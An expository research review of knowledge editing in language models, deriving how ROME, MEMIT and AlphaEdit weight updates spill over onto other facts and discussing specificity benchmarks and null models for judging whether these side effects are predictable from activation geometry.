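# Are the side effects of knowledge edits in language models random or predictable from the geometry of their activations?

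## Knowledge edits, their side effects, and what it would mean to predict them

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques for changing one fact in a trained language model without retraining the whole model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its factual knowledge is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some of that knowledge is wrong from the start, and some goes out of date. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to replace a single fact by changing the weights directly. But a weight that contributes to one answer also contributes to many others, so an edit that changes the intended answer usually disturbs some unintended ones. Researchers don't yet know whether these side effects are random or predictable from the geometry of the model's internal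 states. Anyone who could predict them would know what to check after an edit, or when not to make one.

Most work in the field writes a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. A knowledge edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object o with a new object, o*. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues changed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, so that (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) became (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome). The edit affected more than the sentence they inserted. An early version of the paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (2022), reproduces the edited model's directions from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower, which describe a train from Berlin Hauptbahnhof to Rome that takes 5 hours and 50 minutes. The destination follows from the edit, but the journey time is far too short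 for the real trip.

Meng and colleagues made this edit with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats one layer in the middle of the network as a lookup table, in which a vector called the key identifies the subject and the layer returns a second vector, the value, with information about that subject. The method changes the layer's weights so that the key for "Eiffel Tower" returns a value that leads to "Rome". The change is rank-one, meaning that it responds to a single input direction and writes a single output direction. ROME's successor MEMIT, described in *Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit is similar, but it removes, as far as it can, any part of the weight change that would act on the keys of a large sample of other facts. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the new sentence,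 and some versions limit how far any weight can move.

### Side effects, logical consequences and general damage

Suppose the edit makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model should then give Italy as the tower's country, which is a logical consequence of the edit. If it also starts to place the Louvre in Rome, that is a side effect, because the new fact doesn't imply it. If it begins to repeat itself or fails reading tests it used to pass, that is a broader loss of ability.

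The literature uses the term "ripple effect" both for the logical consequences of an edit and for its side effects, which makes papers easy to misread. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use it for the set of triples that the model must add, alter or delete to match the world after the edit. If an edit moves Rome from Italy to France, the Colosseum should change country as well. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use it for damage to the model's memory of other facts, which an editing method should eliminate. A perfect editor would therefore produce all of Cohen's ripple effects and none of Wang's. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) applies the term to distortions of both related and unrelated facts, and in the same passage criticizes current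 editors for failing to carry an edit through to related knowledge.

Logical consequences of an edit are sometimes hard to distinguish from side effects. Gustave Eiffel's company built the Eiffel Tower for the 1889 World's Fair in Paris. If an edit places the tower in Rome, the fair may have taken place there too, or someone may have moved the tower afterwards. The edited triple doesn't specify which, so if the model changes its answer about the fair, the new answer is neither clearly wrong nor clearly implied by the edit. Cohen and colleagues avoid most such cases by writing explicit rules for each relation (siblings are mutual, locations nest inside one another) and considering only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object.

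General loss of ability needs separate treatment for a different reason. Once a model answers almost everything worse than before, there is little point in trying to find out which facts a particular edit affected. The survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) counts this loss among the side effects, alongside the distortion of particular facts, but researchers measure it differently and usually after many more edits. *SUIT* (2025), which proposes an editing method, inserts 1,000 facts and then averages the model's scores on six standard language tests. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) traces the loss to weights that move too far from their original values, which makes the model overfit to the edited facts, and the effect builds up with each edit.

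### What a specificity test measures

Specificity is the share of tested facts outside the edit that keep their old answer. The most widely used test relies on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts compiled by Meng and colleagues. Each record includes ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the relation and the old object. For the Eiffel Tower, these would be about other sights in Paris, such as the Louvre. The edited model passes a prompt if it still gives the old object (Paris) a higher probability than the new one (Rome).

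GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, passes only 78.1 per cent of these prompts before any edit. It passes 75.4 per cent after a ROME edit and 40.4 per cent after plain fine-tuning. The small drop under ROME is a net change, so it may combine some answers that improved by accident with others that got worse.

The test is also lenient. If the edited model moves the Louvre to Madrid, it passes as long as Paris remains likelier than Rome. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, and an experiment by Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, shows how much it can matter. They trained six small models on artificial facts, edited them with ROME, and tested the other facts about the edited subject. In one 12-layer model, the old object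 stayed likelier than the edit's new object for 82 per cent of these facts, but the model still gave the old answer for only 25 per cent. For the difference, about 57 per cent of the facts, the model must have given some third answer, which the standard CounterFact score does not detect. This was the widest gap among the six models (the narrowest was about 20 points), and toy models with 200 entities may behave differently from large ones.

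zsRE, the other standard dataset, has a different weakness. It pairs each edit with one unrelated question, and in the experiments of Meng and colleagues no editor moved the specificity score by more than about one point, including editors that did severe damage on CounterFact. They explain that the questions come from a very large space of possible facts, whereas damage mostly falls on neighbouring subjects. Moreover, the model may never have held the facts in question. Liu, Xu and colleagues sampled 2,000 of the questions and found that the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the dataset's answer on only about 33 per cent of them. Their remedy is to drop the reference answers and compare the model's output probabilities before and after the edit. *SUIT* takes a simpler route with the same aim: it records the model's own earlier answer and checks whether the first one to four tokens survive.

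Even with these repairs, a test can only detect changes in the facts that somebody thought to include. The neighbourhood prompts for the Eiffel Tower include no question about its architect or about the Brandenburg Gate. Cohen and colleagues add questions about the edited subject's other properties (giving a person a new sibling should not change who their mother is). Wang and colleagues test against some 30,000 triples from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, which catches more changes but still misses any outside those triples.

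### Activation space, and a test without a list

One way around the list is to look inside the model. As a text passes through the network, each layer represents each token by a vector of numbers, its hidden state (1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL). If we read these numbers as coordinates, every input becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions. This is the activation space of the layer. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b in it is cosine similarity:

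cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity depends on the directions of two vectors, not their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, use this space to build EVK-Bench, a benchmark that doesn't need a list of further facts. They convert CounterFact prompts into embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They then add Gaussian noise to the tokens of the subject, the tokens of the relation, or the whole prompt, which gives 6,000 shifted inputs. A shifted input doesn't correspond to any sentence that someone could type, so it has no correct answer to compare against. They therefore feed the same input to the model before and after editing and take the cosine similarity of the two final hidden states, scaled so that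 an unedited model scores 100.

After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL scored 67.7 on this measure, GPT-J 87.1 and Llama 3 8B 83.3. ROME left all three models between 52 and 56. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that conventional benchmarks may overestimate how robust the editors are. They compare the 67.7 with AlphaEdit's 99.6 per cent success at inserting the new facts, which is not quite fair because the two numbers measure different things. CounterFact's own specificity score for the same model had already fallen from 78.7 to 70.1. A score of 67.7 also doesn't mean that a third of the model's facts have changed, because the most probable next word can stay the same after a large turn in the hidden state or change after a slight one. The noise is also equally strong in every direction and isn't tied to any particular meaning.

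The benchmark gives evidence that editing changes the model's internal states in regions that the neighbourhood prompts do not cover. This is a reason to qualify the claim in a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), that AlphaEdit and a later method called CrispEdit have "largely reduced" the side effects of ROME and MEMIT. On the same 1,000-edit test, AlphaEdit scored two to three points higher than MEMIT on the GPT models and slightly lower on Llama 3.

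Cosine similarity needs to be interpreted with some caution. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) points out that activation geometry depends on the coordinates a model happens to use. In principle, one could stretch a layer's activations along one axis and adjust the next layer to compensate, which would change the angles between activations without changing the model's answers. The paper compared ten independently trained models and found a mean rank agreement of 0.62 between their mid-layer geometries, against 0.88 for a geometry derived from the models' predictions. Two inputs that are close together in one model may therefore be further apart in another, so whether closeness tracks meaning needs to be tested each time.

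Apart from distances, activation space has directions. A semantic direction is one along which a single meaning changes, for example from a capital city to its country. If that step is the same for different capitals, four points form an analogy parallelogram:

```
Paris  ------->  France
  |                |
  v                v
Rome   ------->  Italy
```

The two horizontal arrows represent the step from capital to country. When they have the same length and direction, so do the two vertical arrows, which lead from each French item to its Italian counterpart. The vectors then satisfy France − Paris + Rome = Italy. Real models fit this picture only approximately, and better for some relations than for others.

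The parallelogram suggests a specific prediction about an edit's side effects. Moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome corresponds to a step along the vertical arrow. If the edit shifted other facts along the same arrow, the Louvre would also move to Rome, but the basilica of Fourvière, which is in Lyon, would move to whichever Italian city is to Rome as Lyon is to Paris, perhaps Milan. If the edit instead replaced the object of every fact it affected with Rome, the basilica would move to Rome too.

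### Which facts, by how much, and into what

Predicting side effects involves three questions, and evidence on one may not help answer the others. The first is which facts change. An edit might change facts about the Louvre or the Fourvière basilica, or even one as remote as the boiling point of water. The second is how much they change. The probability of "Paris" as the Louvre's location might fall from 0.90 to 0.85, which no reader would notice, or to 0.10. The third is what the model's new answer is.

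Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) uses the shift in the old answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Wang and colleagues use perplexity, which rises as the model finds a sentence less likely. *KLOD* (2026) measures drift in the whole distribution over possible next tokens. These measures can all detect a disturbance, but none identifies the new answer. The CounterFact score does not identify it either, because it only compares the old object with the edit's new one. This partly explains why researchers know more about where side effects occur than about what the new answers are.

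In a case from Meng and colleagues, the same edit changed the answer about the same bystander in different ways, depending on the editing method. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it gave Pierre Curie's field as medicine, then prompted it about Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom the unedited model described as an astronomer. After edits with two learned editors, KE and MEND, the model gave Millikan's field as medicine too. After fine-tuning, it gave "the study of the physical and biological aspects of the human mind", which was neither its original answer nor the one the edit introduced.

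Research on activation steering gives an idea of what a proper forecast involves. This related technique adds a vector to a model's hidden states while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering towards one behaviour affects others, across 67 behaviours and three open models. They used the unsteered model to forecast the size and direction of each effect separately, and compared the direction forecasts with simple baselines. The side effects were largely predictable, although existing similarity-based rules could not explain them. The result may not carry over to knowledge edits, because a behaviour can grow stronger or weaker, whereas an edited model's answer can become any of thousands of words.

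### What "random" would mean

A language model computes its output by fixed arithmetic. If we apply the same edit to the same weights, enter the same prompt and always take the most probable token, we get the same answer every time, apart from rounding errors. In that sense no side effect is random. We can find an edit's side effects by making the edit and running the model, but a forecaster has to predict them from less information, such as the activations of the unedited model or only the meanings of the words. Whether a side effect counts as random therefore depends on what information the forecaster has.

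The weights can therefore determine side effects that can't be predicted from the meaning of the facts. ROME, for example, reads its key at the last token of the subject's name. The keys for "Eiffel Tower" and "Willis Tower" might be close together because both names end in the same word, even though one building is in Paris and the other is in Chicago. If an edit to one then spread to the other, a forecaster could predict it from the keys but not from the meaning of the two facts.

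To claim that side effects follow a pattern, we need a null model, which defines the "random" result we compare them with. Here, "random" means that every tested fact is equally likely to change, however close it is to the edited one. The simplest null model is a shuffle. We keep the number of changed facts fixed, randomly reassign the changes among all the tested facts many times, and count how often a shuffled set is at least as close to the Eiffel Tower as the real one. This null model is too easy to beat because it doesn't account for some facts being fragile. If the model only barely preferred the old answer, almost any disturbance will change it. For a stricter null model, we can make a random weight change of the same size and rank in the same layer and record which answers change. We can also edit an unrelated fact, such as the location of Mount Fuji. If these controls change the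 same facts as the original edit, closeness to the Eiffel Tower doesn't explain why those facts changed.

For the size of a change, "random" means that closeness to the edited fact does not help predict how far an answer shifts, once we account for how firmly the model held that answer. The random weight change is useful here too because it shows how large a shift an undirected disturbance would cause. Wang and colleagues, who worked only with GPT-2 XL, instead use a fixed cut-off. They found that perplexity changes after an edit roughly follow a normal distribution, and they call a change significant when it exceeds the mean by two standard deviations. This cut-off can't replace the comparison with a random weight change, because about 2.3 per cent of the values in any normal distribution lie above it, whether or not there is a pattern behind them.

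The new answer is the hardest of the three to compare with chance, because a model that no longer places the Louvre in Paris will most likely name another large city even if the side effect is random. "Random" must therefore mean that the edit has no influence on which plausible answer the model gives. One null model predicts the answer that ranked second before the edit, and another predicts the most common answer for the relation. A forecast from semantic directions should also beat the simple rule that every changed answer becomes "Rome", which uses no geometry. For parallelograms, a further control is to replace the step from Paris to Rome with the step from another edit, such as Paris to Tokyo. If the borrowed step predicts the new answers equally well, the parallelogram reflects something about cities in general rather than this edit.

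## How a single edit reaches other facts

At the one layer that ROME changes, a few lines of algebra give the exact effect of an edit on every other input, using only vectors from the unedited model and the new value that ROME writes. The effect on the model's answer is uncertain because it also depends on how the rest of the network processes the changed vector.

### The layer as a memory

Each layer of these models has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP multiplies the token's hidden state by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. The layer then adds the MLP's output to the hidden state. ROME changes only W. The input to W is called the key, k, and the output is called the value, v, so Wk = v.

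Meng and colleagues used a method they call causal tracing to choose where to edit. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, which lowered the probability that GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored the original hidden states one at a time. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of the information about the fact therefore passes through that position, though not all of it.

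To edit the Eiffel Tower's location, ROME first computes a key, k*. It puts about 50 short random texts in front of the name, reads the key at the name's last token each time, and averages the results. Then, without changing any weights, it uses gradient descent to find a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Rome" when the layer outputs it. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Eiffel Tower is a" close to what they were before.

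What remains is to find a new matrix that returns v* for k* and disturbs everything else as little as possible. Suppose the layer already stores many pairs, with the keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. ROME assumes that training has left W at the least-squares solution, which minimises ‖WK − V‖². Setting the gradient to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The matrix C = KKᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, and it measures how strongly keys tend to point in each direction. ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia text because nobody can list every key a model uses.

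The new matrix Ŵ should minimise the same error under the constraint Ŵk* = v*. A Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ, adds one term to the previous equation:

ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Inserting this into Ŵk* = v* fixes the multiplier:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The update is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. The row, (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, determines how strongly the update affects the layer's output for each input, and the column, Λ, determines what the update adds to that output.

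### What every other key receives

Multiplying the new matrix by any other key k gives the side effect at this layer:

Ŵk = Wk + α(k)(v* − Wk*)

α(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The spillover coefficient α(k) is the fraction of the edit's value change, v* − Wk*, that another input receives. The edited key has a coefficient of 1. An input with a coefficient of 0.3 gets 30 per cent of the change, one with 0 gets none, and one with a negative coefficient moves the opposite way. A single edit shifts every value along the same line, and inputs differ only in how far they move along it. A later section discusses whether that line amounts to a step from Paris to Rome in the sense of an analogy.

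The formula for α(k) doesn't include the new object, so an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome has the same spillover coefficient for every other input as one that moves it to Tokyo. The two edits differ only in the value change that the coefficients multiply. Anyone with access to the unedited model can therefore rank other facts by how exposed they are at the edited layer before choosing the new answer.

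An edit is most likely to affect other facts about the same subject. In "The Eiffel Tower was designed by", the words "was designed by" come after the name, and these models process text from left to right. Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Everything is Editable*, point out that a key taken at the subject therefore contains no information about later words. When the preceding text is the same, the tower's location, architect and height share one key, so they all receive the full change. An edit to the location can leave the architect unchanged only if later layers ignore the change when the prompt is about the architect. This fits the result of Takahashi and colleagues described earlier, in which a small model lost most of its other answers about the edited subject.

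A two-dimensional example shows how the coefficient behaves for other subjects. Let C have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that keys are typically twice as large in the first coordinate as in the second. Let the edited key be k* = (2, 1) and the value change (4, −2). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 2, which gives these results:

| Key k | Cosine with k* | Spillover α(k) | Change in the layer's output |
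|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the edited key | 1.00 | 1 | (4, −2) |
| (2, 0) | 0.89 | 0.5 | (2, −1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.5 | (2, −1) |
| (2, −1) | 0.60 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The keys (2, 0) and (0, 1) receive the same change, although (2, 0) is twice as similar to the edited key by cosine. The key (2, −1) is more similar to the edited key than (0, 1) is, but it receives no change.

### Why similarity and spillover part ways

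The difference comes from C⁻¹, which gives less weight to directions in which many keys are large. Many keys have a large first coordinate, so two keys that share one have little distinctive in common. This is easier to see after whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the keys spread equally in all directions. Here, whitening halves the first coordinate, so the edited key becomes (1, 1) and the other three become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The first two of those three now make the same angle with the edited key, and the third is at right angles to it. The spillover coefficient is the dot product of the whitened edited key and another whitened key, divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key.

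Spillover also depends on a key's length. The key (4, 0) has the same cosine with k* as (2, 0), but its coefficient is 1 instead of 0.5. Unlike cosine similarity, spillover is not symmetric. An edit at (2, 1) passes half of its change to (2, 0), but an edit at (2, 0) passes all of its change to (2, 1).

Without C⁻¹, the coefficient would be k*ᵀk / k*ᵀk*, which equals the cosine whenever the two keys have the same length. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) both give ROME's update in this simpler form. A reader who took the formula from either paper would expect plain similarity to predict the side effects. In the example, if C sums over all stored keys, the squared coefficients for those keys add up to 0.5 under ROME's update and 0.68 under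 the simpler one. ROME disturbs other facts as little as possible in the sense that it minimises this total, but it doesn't protect any particular fact.

Gu and colleagues also derive a bound on unintended change. They write an edit as ΔW = UVᵀ, where the columns of V are input directions and those of U are output directions. For any input z that ought to stay as it was,

‖ΔWz‖ ≤ ‖U‖ ‖Vᵀz‖

An edit therefore does not affect z if z has no component along the input directions. For a single ROME edit, both sides of the bound equal |α(z)| ‖v* − Wk*‖, so the bound adds nothing to the exact formula. It becomes useful for several edits together, whose changes may partly cancel.

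Their measurements are harder to use. They report that the "right vectors" of single ROME edits on Llama 2 7B have an average length of 2.77, and conclude that the resulting disturbance is too small for standard tests to detect. But they say these vectors come from backpropagating towards the new answer, which is how ROME finds v*, a vector on the output side, whereas V in the bound contains input directions.

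In a further experiment, they chose five entities to protect and penalised ROME for any overlap with their activations. With a penalty weight above 0.05, the edit failed to converge within 1,000 steps. This shows that ROME's own procedure, with the penalty added, doesn't find an update that makes the edit and leaves all five values unchanged. Such an update exists as long as the edited key, k*, isn't a linear combination of the five protected keys. Some input direction is then orthogonal to all five but not to k*, and a rank-one update along it achieves both goals. They take the failure as a sign that editing and preservation conflict in principle, arguing that the two goals agree only if the protected keys are parallel to k*, but that conclusion is too strong.

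### Many facts at once, and protected directions

MEMIT inserts a batch of facts by the same least-squares reasoning. Let K₁ hold the keys of the new facts and R their value changes, one column each. The update at a layer is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The value for another key k then changes by a weighted sum of all the value changes in the batch, so its change no longer has to lie along one line. If the batch changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome and Pierre Curie's profession to physician, the Louvre's value may shift slightly in the direction of both changes.

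MEMIT also treats a new fact as one more pair to fit, not as a constraint the layer must satisfy. With one fact in the batch, the coefficient becomes k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (1 + k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). In the example, the edited key gets two thirds of the requested change, and (2, 0) and (0, 1) get one third each, so their exposure relative to the edited fact is still one half.

A second complication is that MEMIT edits several layers in succession. The formula is exact at the first layer. By the second, the first edit has changed the hidden states of other inputs, and with them the keys that enter the next edited matrix, so anyone predicting side effects has to carry the change forward from layer to layer. Deng and colleagues also moved MEMIT's five-layer window up and down the network and found that its starting layer hardly affected the edit's success. Two edits that insert the same fact equally well may therefore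 change layers with different overlaps and have different side effects.

AlphaEdit tries to remove the spillover in advance. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia triples in a matrix K₀ and look for input directions that none of these keys use. These directions form the null space, and an update that responds only to them leaves the values of all sampled keys unchanged. In practice they compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, discard those with eigenvalues above 0.01, and build a projection matrix P from the rest. For a first edit of one fact, their formula reduces to the coefficient

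α(k) = (k*ᵀPk) / (1 + k*ᵀPk*)

The edit can affect a key only through the part that P doesn't remove. Because the cut-off is 0.01 rather than zero, even the sampled facts are only approximately protected.

The projection can also change facts that ROME would have left alone. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the cut-off is 2, so that P deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second. The key (2, 0) is now unaffected. But the edited key and (0, 1) are identical after the projection, so both get a coefficient of 0.5. The key (2, −1), which ROME left untouched, gets −0.5, a change as large as the edited fact's but in the opposite direction.

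It is unclear how much room the projection leaves for new facts in a real model. Gu and colleagues measured the rank of a related matrix in five layers with 14,336 dimensions each, and found values between 14,293 and 14,326. They call this the rank of P in one place and the rank of K₀K₀ᵀ in another. If it is the rank of P, AlphaEdit shields only 10 to 43 directions in each layer and leaves thousands open for new facts. If it is the rank of K₀K₀ᵀ, only 10 to 43 directions are open. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the 98.9 per cent success that Fang and colleagues report after inserting 2,000 facts into Llama 3 8B.

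Over those 2,000 edits, CounterFact specificity fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiment and got 69.0. MEMIT ended at 51.6 in the original comparison, so the projection does help, but a loss of more than 20 points doesn't look like a guarantee. Suresh and Hariharan note two conditions on the proof: it covers one fixed sample of facts, and it assumes that the editor has located the subject's key correctly. (The effect of piling up edits has a section of its own further on.)

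Park, Kim and Jo (2025) found another source of overlap in *Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings*, which introduced SUIT. They extracted the directions that account for most of the total size of 10,000 subjects' keys. Very different subjects have similar components along these directions, so an edit that uses them affects all of those subjects a little. SUIT subtracts these directions from the key before editing and restricts the value change to two directions. On Llama 3 8B, SUIT reached 74.2 per cent specificity, compared with AlphaEdit's 31.0, on a test that requires the model to keep the answer it gave before the edit. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes, so the change to the key may account for only part of the gain.

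### Which facts overlap

If every key were at right angles to every other in whitened space, all spillover coefficients would be zero and edits would have no side effects. But a model has far more facts than dimensions, so some of their keys must overlap, which researchers call superposition. In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap by computing the spillover coefficient for every pair of 128 subjects from CounterFact, at every layer of eleven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families and GPT-J.

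Most coefficients were close to zero, but the distribution had long tails because a few pairs overlapped strongly. It was more concentrated around zero in larger models and less concentrated in later layers. In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, most whitened keys were at nearly 90 degrees to one another, but the raw keys showed no such pattern. An edit will therefore probably have almost no effect, at the edited layer, on another fact chosen at random. However, a small number of facts receive a large share of the change, and a test with ten neighbourhood prompts can easily miss them.

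Hu and colleagues think these few facts are related in meaning. At the first layer of four models, the coefficient between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, which they connect with both men being native speakers of Russian. They write that an edit there changing Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. In GPT-J, the coefficient was 1.00 both for this pair and for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1".

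A simpler explanation may be that the paired names end in the same token. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP in its first layer processes each token before attention has added information from other tokens. Two names with the same final token therefore have identical keys there. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky both end in "ovsky", and both operating systems end in "1". If the tokenizer splits the names at those points, the shared endings alone would produce a coefficient of exactly 1.00. These pairs are an extreme case, because editing methods usually change later layers, where attention has already mixed in the rest of the name. They do confirm that an edit can spread through a shared word ending, as in the earlier example of the Eiffel Tower and the Willis Tower.

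Meaning seems to play a larger part in the matches found by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024). *Keys to Robust Edits* searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the places where Llama 2's keys came closest, after whitening, to those of CounterFact subjects. The best match for Michael Jordan was the word "Kobe" in a passage about career assists. For the BMW Z3 it was a Toyota Celica in a rally report, and for East China Normal University it was a sentence about the location of a Chinese city. An edit to Jordan would therefore probably disturb text about Kobe Bryant. But these are the closest matches from a very large pool, so they don't show how often related facts overlap in general. The scores are also raw products, k*ᵀC⁻¹k, which haven't been normalized to show what fraction of the edit reaches each match.

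### One fact, many keys

A fact's key depends on the wording of the subject's name and on the text before it, although the discussion so far has assumed one key per fact. Yan and colleagues measured how much the key changes for 100 CounterFact facts, using a normalised whitened similarity that equals 1 for the original key. Rephrasing the subject generally reduced the similarity to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. Shuffling the tokens of the name had a similar effect. When 512 tokens of unrelated text preceded the prompt, the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

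ROME's edits succeeded on every fact in its original wording, but on only 61 per cent when the subject was rephrased, 13 per cent when it was shuffled and 90 per cent after a long unrelated text. For example, a model edited to place Slovenia in Antarctica may still place the "Republic of Slovenia" in Europe. To test whether differences between the keys caused these failures, Yan and colleagues trained a small module that brings the keys of different wordings closer together. On rephrasings that the module hadn't seen in training, ROME's success rose from 62.6 to 75.5 per cent, while the share of related facts left intact fell slightly, from 96.1 to 94.6 per cent.

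The same instability must apply to facts the edit didn't target. The Louvre has a range of spillover coefficients, one for each way of mentioning it, so a forecast made from a single prompt can be exact for that prompt and wrong for a paraphrase. Side effects that appear or disappear depending on the wording will look random to anyone who tests only a few sentences.

### Where exact prediction stops

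The edited matrix processes every token, not only the last token of a subject's name. A question about the Louvre therefore has separate coefficients for "Louvre", "located", "in" and each other token, and the resulting changes all enter the rest of the network. Each change is known exactly at the edited layer, but later layers rescale the hidden states and apply more nonlinear functions, so half the value change need not have half the effect.

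Meng and colleagues propose that the middle layers gather information about a subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies it to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. If so, the effect of an edit also depends on the question. The same shift at "Louvre" could strongly affect the answer when the prompt asks for a city and barely affect it when the prompt asks for an opening date. ROME also optimized v* for its effect on sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and nothing in the method controls what a fraction of that change does when the layer adds it to another subject's value.

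The last step is a threshold. Yan and colleagues work out how large a value change has to be to replace one answer with another, under the simplifying assumption that a single attention layer connects the edited layer to the output. Applied to a bystander, their argument gives a short condition. Let m be the margin by which the old answer's logit exceeds that of "Rome" before the edit, and let g be the amount by which the full value change would reduce this margin. The model switches to "Rome" if

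α(k) g > m

Suppose the model has only two candidate answers for the Louvre, Paris and Rome, and gives Paris a probability of 0.90, a margin of about 2.2. If g is 4, a coefficient of 0.5 lowers the probability of Paris to 0.55, and the answer stays the same. A coefficient of 0.6 lowers it to 0.45, and the answer changes to Rome. A fact with a margin of 1 would change at any coefficient above 0.25. Whether a fact changes therefore depends on its margin as well as the amount of spillover.

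Measurements on CounterFact show changes too small to cross the threshold. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the old object an average of 5.0 percentage points more probability than the new one on the neighbourhood prompts. Meng and colleagues found that a ROME edit reduced this lead to 4.2 points, a drop of about a sixth, which is much larger than the relative drop in specificity.

An edit can also cause errors after the first word of an answer, which many tests don't check. Gu and colleagues give the example of an edit to the career of the basketball player Klay Thompson. The model had correctly said that Stephen Curry played only for the Golden State Warriors, but after the edit it credited him with a title at the Toronto Raptors. The edit still scored perfectly on the standard test for unrelated facts. In a small trial with 20 main questions, they had people rate full answers from 0 to 5.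 After edits with AlphaEdit, 96.2 per cent of unrelated facts passed the standard test, but the average rating for one of the two sets of related questions fell from 3.60 to 2.90.

Two of the three quantities in the threshold condition, the spillover coefficient and the margin, come directly from the unedited model. The third, g, depends on all the computation between the edited layer and the output. A gradient through those layers gives an estimate of g that becomes less reliable as the shift grows. The only other way to find g is to add the change and run the model.

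## Which facts are affected, and how strongly

An edit to the Eiffel Tower's location could spread to other facts about the tower, such as its architect, or to other facts about location, such as where the Louvre is. These two routes are hard to compare in real models because nobody knows exactly which facts a model has learned. Takahashi and colleagues avoided this problem by training the small models described earlier on made-up facts. They generated graphs of 200 entities and 50 relations, gave each entity and relation five interchangeable names, and wrote every fact as three tokens: a subject, a relation and an object. The models use the GPT-2 architecture with 6, 12 or 24 layers, and after training they completed about 99 per cent of the facts correctly.

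Three of the models learned from a graph that links entities at random, so most entities have a similar number of facts. The other three learned from a graph with hubs, in which a few entities have many facts and most have few. Takahashi and colleagues edited single facts with ROME in the first layer, which they chose based on causal tracing. The table shows how many other facts the model still answered the same way, and how strongly the update acted on those other facts. Strength here means how far the update moved the layer's output along the edit's single output direction.

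| Model | Same subject: kept answer | Same relation: kept answer | Same subject: update strength | Same relation: update strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 6 layers | 57.2% | 99.96% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Random graph, 12 layers | 39.6% | 99.75% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Random graph, 24 layers | 35.9% | 99.05% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Hub graph, 6 layers | 47.6% | 99.86% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Hub graph, 12 layers | 24.8% | 99.93% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
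| Hub graph, 24 layers | 16.5% | 99.80% | 5.9 | 4.7 |

In every model, at least 99 per cent of the facts that shared only the relation with the edited fact kept their answer, compared with between 17 and 57 per cent of facts about the edited subject. This fits the algebra of the edited layer, where facts that begin with the same subject have the same key and so receive the whole value change.

Overlap at the edited layer isn't enough to predict which answers change. In the 24-layer hub model, the update acted on relation-sharing facts about 80 per cent as strongly as on subject-sharing ones, yet nearly all of the relation-sharing facts survived and most of the subject-sharing ones did not. The measurement may partly explain this, because Takahashi and colleagues don't specify the token at which they read the key. If they included the relation's token, which is the same in every fact that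 shares the relation, it would raise the average for those facts even if their subjects didn't overlap with the edited one.

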